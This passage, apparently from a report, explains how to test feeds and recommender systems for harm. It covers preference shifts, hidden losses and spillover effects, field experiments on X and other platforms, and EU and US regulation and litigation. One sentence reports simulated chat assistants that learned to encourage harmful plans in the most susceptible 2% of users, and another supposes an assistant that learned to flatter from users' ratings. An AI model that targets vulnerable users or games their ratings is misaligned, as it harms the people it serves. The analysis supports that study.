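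We can't tell from the ratings which feed is better in this case. Adding up the columns puts B ahead, 12 to 11, but that has the same weaknesses as adding up the scores of a person's earlier and later selves. The company has to decide whose preferences count or use the outcome it named before release.

In the second case, both groups rate B above A. This result holds despite the preference shift, because even people whose tastes developed under A prefer B. In a third possible case, each group prefers the feed it does not have. That would suggest that people tire of whatever they are used to, and the company might do better to alternate the two feeds.

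The test covers only the differences between these two feeds. If both feeds play short clips automatically, both groups may have changed in the same way and agree for that reason. Asking people who have just joined the same question helps detect this.

The company should mix items from both feeds and leave them unlabelled, so that the feed's name doesn't affect people's ratings. If the difference between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, about 200 people in each group are enough for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of half a point. Reading a sample for ten minutes can't show people what a feed is like to use every day, so some people in each group should switch feeds for several weeks before they answer.

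### Breaks, limits and people who left

Taking the system away shows whether a change in users' valuations lasts. In the first case above, the company could move a random half of B's users to feed A for a few months and see whether their rating of A rises from 4 to 7. Similarly, the news app could restore long articles to test for sour grapes. The clearest bad result is that people value the service less after time without it, as they did after four weeks in the Facebook deactivation experiment.

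The break has to last until the habit has faded. In the digital addiction experiment, the effect of paying people to cut down shrank by more than a third between the first three weeks after the payments stopped and the next three. At that rate, the effect would take about 15 weeks to shrink to a tenth of its size.

A company can also test a new version by offering limits on use. It gives a random half of the users of each version an easy way to cap their daily use, then compares how far use falls. If limits reduce use by 5% under the old version and 20% under the new one, the new version is producing more use that people would not choose in advance. In the same experiment, 89% of people who could set limits did so after the surveys guided them through it. Low take-up of a setting that is hard to find therefore would not show that users don't want limits.

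The company also has to survey the people who left, because their losses can outweigh everyone else's gains, and a survey of the remaining users would miss this. Suppose 10% of users leave after a change, and the 90% who stay report an average gain of 0.3 points. If those who left lost more than 2.7 points on average, the change made users as a whole worse off.

### Losses hidden in an average

A change that gives 98% of people a gain of 2 and the other 2% a loss of 50 has an average effect of

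0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 50 = +0.96.

The median user gains 2, so the company's summary would look excellent by either measure. With losses of this size, the average stays positive until nearly 4% of users are harmed. This is a realistic worry for systems that treat people differently. In simulations, for example, chat assistants learned to encourage harmful plans in only the most susceptible 2% of users.

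To find such losses, the company should compare how many people in each group report a severe loss. If 1% of users normally do and the new version raises that to 3%, a test with 1,000 people in each group would find about 10 cases with the old version and 30 with the new one. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap.

Comparing the two groups in this way can still miss harm. If half of all users go from 3 to 7 and the other half go from 7 to 3, the new version has as many 3s and 7s as the old one, even though it has made half its users much worse off. The company can detect this only by recording where each person started.

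The company should also name in advance the groups most likely to suffer, such as children, people who use the service late at night, or people who have tried to stop gambling. Searching through groups afterwards produces false alarms. With 20 unrelated groups, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to be affected when none is. If a search finds an effect, the company should check it on a fresh sample before acting on it or dismissing it.

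These tests don't show whether a small gain for many people can justify a large loss for a few, but a team that releases a system because the average result improved is assuming that it can.

### Effects that spread and habits that build slowly

A randomised trial compares people who have the new system with people who do not. It gives a wrong estimate of the system's effect if the system also affects the second group.

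Suppose a new ranking makes a user's posts 2 points less hostile, and every 10% of their friends who have it makes their posts another 1 point less hostile, whether or not the user has it. In a trial on a random 10% of users, about 10% of each user's friends have the new ranking. Hostility falls by 3 points among users who have it and by 1 point among everyone else, so the trial measures an effect of 2 points. Giving it to everyone would reduce hostility by 12 points.

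The error can go the other way, as when the navigation app sends everyone down the same side street and jams it. Creators add to the problem, because few will change what they make to suit a ranking that only a small share of their audience sees.

A company can measure these effects by varying how many people in a place get the new system. In the ranking example, it could give the new version to 10% of users in some towns and 90% in others. If friends mostly live in the same town, people without it would improve by 1 point in the first set of towns and 9 in the second, which shows how far the effect spreads. This test is much less precise, because a company with 40 towns effectively has only 40 subjects, however many people live in them.

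A short trial can miss the harm from slow-forming habits even when effects don't spread between users. For example, a feed might immediately raise users' wellbeing by 5 points but build a habit that eventually lowers it by 10. Each week, the habit's effect grows 5% of the remaining way to its full size. After two weeks the net effect is +4.0, and the company releases the feed. After twelve weeks it is +0.4, and after a year it is −4.3. A larger two-week trial would only measure the misleading figure more precisely.

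### Field experiments on real feeds

Outside researchers have run some of these tests on real platforms without the companies' help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on X that *Science* published in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feed before it appeared. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democratic norms, such as support for political violence. The extension treated a post as polarising if it showed at least four of these signs.

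The 1,256 participants took part in the summer of 2024, in two parallel experiments. After three days with their normal feeds, some people in the first experiment spent a week seeing 91% fewer polarising posts than a control group, and some in the second spent a week seeing 23% more. Everyone rated how warmly they felt towards the opposing party, from 0 to 100 degrees. Seeing fewer of these posts raised the rating by 2.1 degrees, and seeing more lowered it by 2.5.

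Effects appeared in both directions, which strengthens the case. But the estimates are rough: the plausible range for the first runs from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. It is also odd that a small increase in exposure had about as large an effect as a near-total removal. People who saw fewer polarising posts reported less anger and sadness when asked inside the feed, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

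Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement, but this gives a company only limited reassurance. People who saw fewer polarising posts reshared 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group. In a study of this size, a fall of more than a third could be chance or a real effect.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger and longer experiment, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers assigned 9,386 Americans either to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, each applied to Facebook, Reddit and X together. Two alternatives moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of those two also moved down insults and outrage. A third chose political posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value, a fourth showed posts that break political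 stereotypes, and the fifth added news from credible outlets.

The researchers named ten main outcomes in advance and pooled the five alternatives. Three outcomes changed:

| Outcome | Effect of the alternative feeds |
|---|---|
| Hostility between political camps | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Reported experience of using the services | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
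| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |

They found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

Hostility, measured as the gap between people's ratings of the two parties, fell by only about 1.5 degrees, and part of the fall came from people rating their own party lower. With ten outcomes tested, one result that barely passes the usual significance threshold could be luck. But all five alternatives moved hostility in the same direction, and the size of the effect is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found.

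The results also show why a designer has to decide beforehand which outcome matters most. Adding news reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations, the largest reduction of the five, but worsened reported experience by 0.068. A company would therefore adopt this feed if it was judging by political hostility and reject it if it was judging by user satisfaction. Ranking constructive posts higher and outrage lower reduced hostility almost as much (0.042) without significantly worsening reported experience, so on this evidence it is the safest choice of the five. The rise in time spent on X suggests that existing rankings do not always maximise use, and that a gentler feed need not cost the company anything.

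Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users adjust to a new algorithm within about three months, and conclude that their experiment probably measured settled effects. That seems reasonable for time spent, but a political outlook may take longer to change. The extension worked only on desktop computers, although most people use social media on their phones, and the experiment could not detect effects that spread between users or change what creators post. The researchers expect a platform-wide change to reduce hostility more than the extension did.

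Keeping people in such a study is difficult. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 3,739 answered the last survey. The analysis covers those who kept the extension for at least a week and answered at least one survey. The researchers found no sign that dropping out differed between feeds or that those who left were unusual. This addresses the most obvious source of bias, though those who left could still have differed in ways the surveys didn't measure.

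Meta and academics ran other experiments during the 2020 election that removed reshared posts or showed less from like-minded sources. Like the test of a newest-first feed, these found no effect on polarisation. Stray and colleagues also cite a 2026 study that moved X users between its algorithmic and newest-first feeds and found no change in hostility between camps. These results suggest that what a ranking promotes matters more than whether an algorithm does the ranking.

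### What outsiders can demand

Independent tests are expensive. Advertising for participants cost the organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge $50 to $90 for each person who installed the extension, according to *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*, and they turned to market research firms instead. Recruiting all 17,095 people through adverts would have cost roughly $0.9 million to $1.5 million. A company can run the same comparison on its own users for very little money, so a legal duty to test, or to let others test, is very valuable.

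The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, imposes such a duty on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks from recommender systems, at least once a year and before releasing features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. These risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The companies must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The Act does not prescribe a method, so a company could rely on a short trial and an average, but an auditor could ask for the steps described above.

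The same Act requires these platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. A company could measure the effect of switching to that version by inviting a random group of users to try it. Comparing people who choose it with everyone else would be misleading, because the two groups probably differed to begin with. Suppose the invitation raises the share using that version from 2% to 12% and lowers average time on the platform by 1 minute a day across everyone invited. If the invitation had no other effect, the whole fall came from the extra 10% who switched, so switching cut their use by about 10 minutes a day each.

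Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances. The ban covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those intended to do so, which makes it easier to apply to a system that nobody designed to manipulate. But the word "purposefully" makes it harder to apply to such a system, and an assistant that learned to flatter from its users' ratings would be a difficult case. A gradual change of taste without significant harm falls outside the ban.

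In the United States, most of the pressure has come from the courts. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., who had used YouTube from age 6 and Instagram from age 9. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jurors, who were not unanimous, found that the companies had designed and run their platforms negligently and failed to warn of risks to minors that they knew about. They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta 70% responsible.

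American law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the case focused on design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* reports that the jurors had to set aside the content K.G.M. saw. They had to decide only whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, not whether it was the sole cause. The verdict is therefore a finding about one person, and gives little evidence of how many other users the same features harm.

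Both companies filed notices of appeal against the verdict in July, after the judge refused a new trial in June (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, but in November a California appeals court declined to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts (Curley, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*, 2026).

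If a company can lose a case because it knew about a risk, its lawyers may prefer that nobody tests for it. Requiring the company to let outsiders investigate avoids that problem. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) describes such a requirement. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay American states up to $17 billion over ten years and to accept an independent auditor who has broad access to information and may speak directly to the states' attorneys general. Meta denies the states' allegations.

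The agreement also changes the product for users under 18. The terms listed by Meta (2026) include a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift, a switch to turn off autoplay and the option of a feed without personalised recommendations. They still needed a judge's approval when the company announced them. Because the limit is on by default, the number of teenagers who keep it will be weak evidence of how many want it. Teenagers can choose whether to turn off autoplay or use the non-personalised feed, so take-up of those options will be better evidence of what they want.

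Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. Meta has an interest in saying so, since it wants TikTok and YouTube to accept the same rules, but an auditor can test the claim. If a limit cuts Instagram use by 30 minutes a day and 20 of those minutes go to other apps, Instagram's records will overstate the reduction in total screen time threefold.
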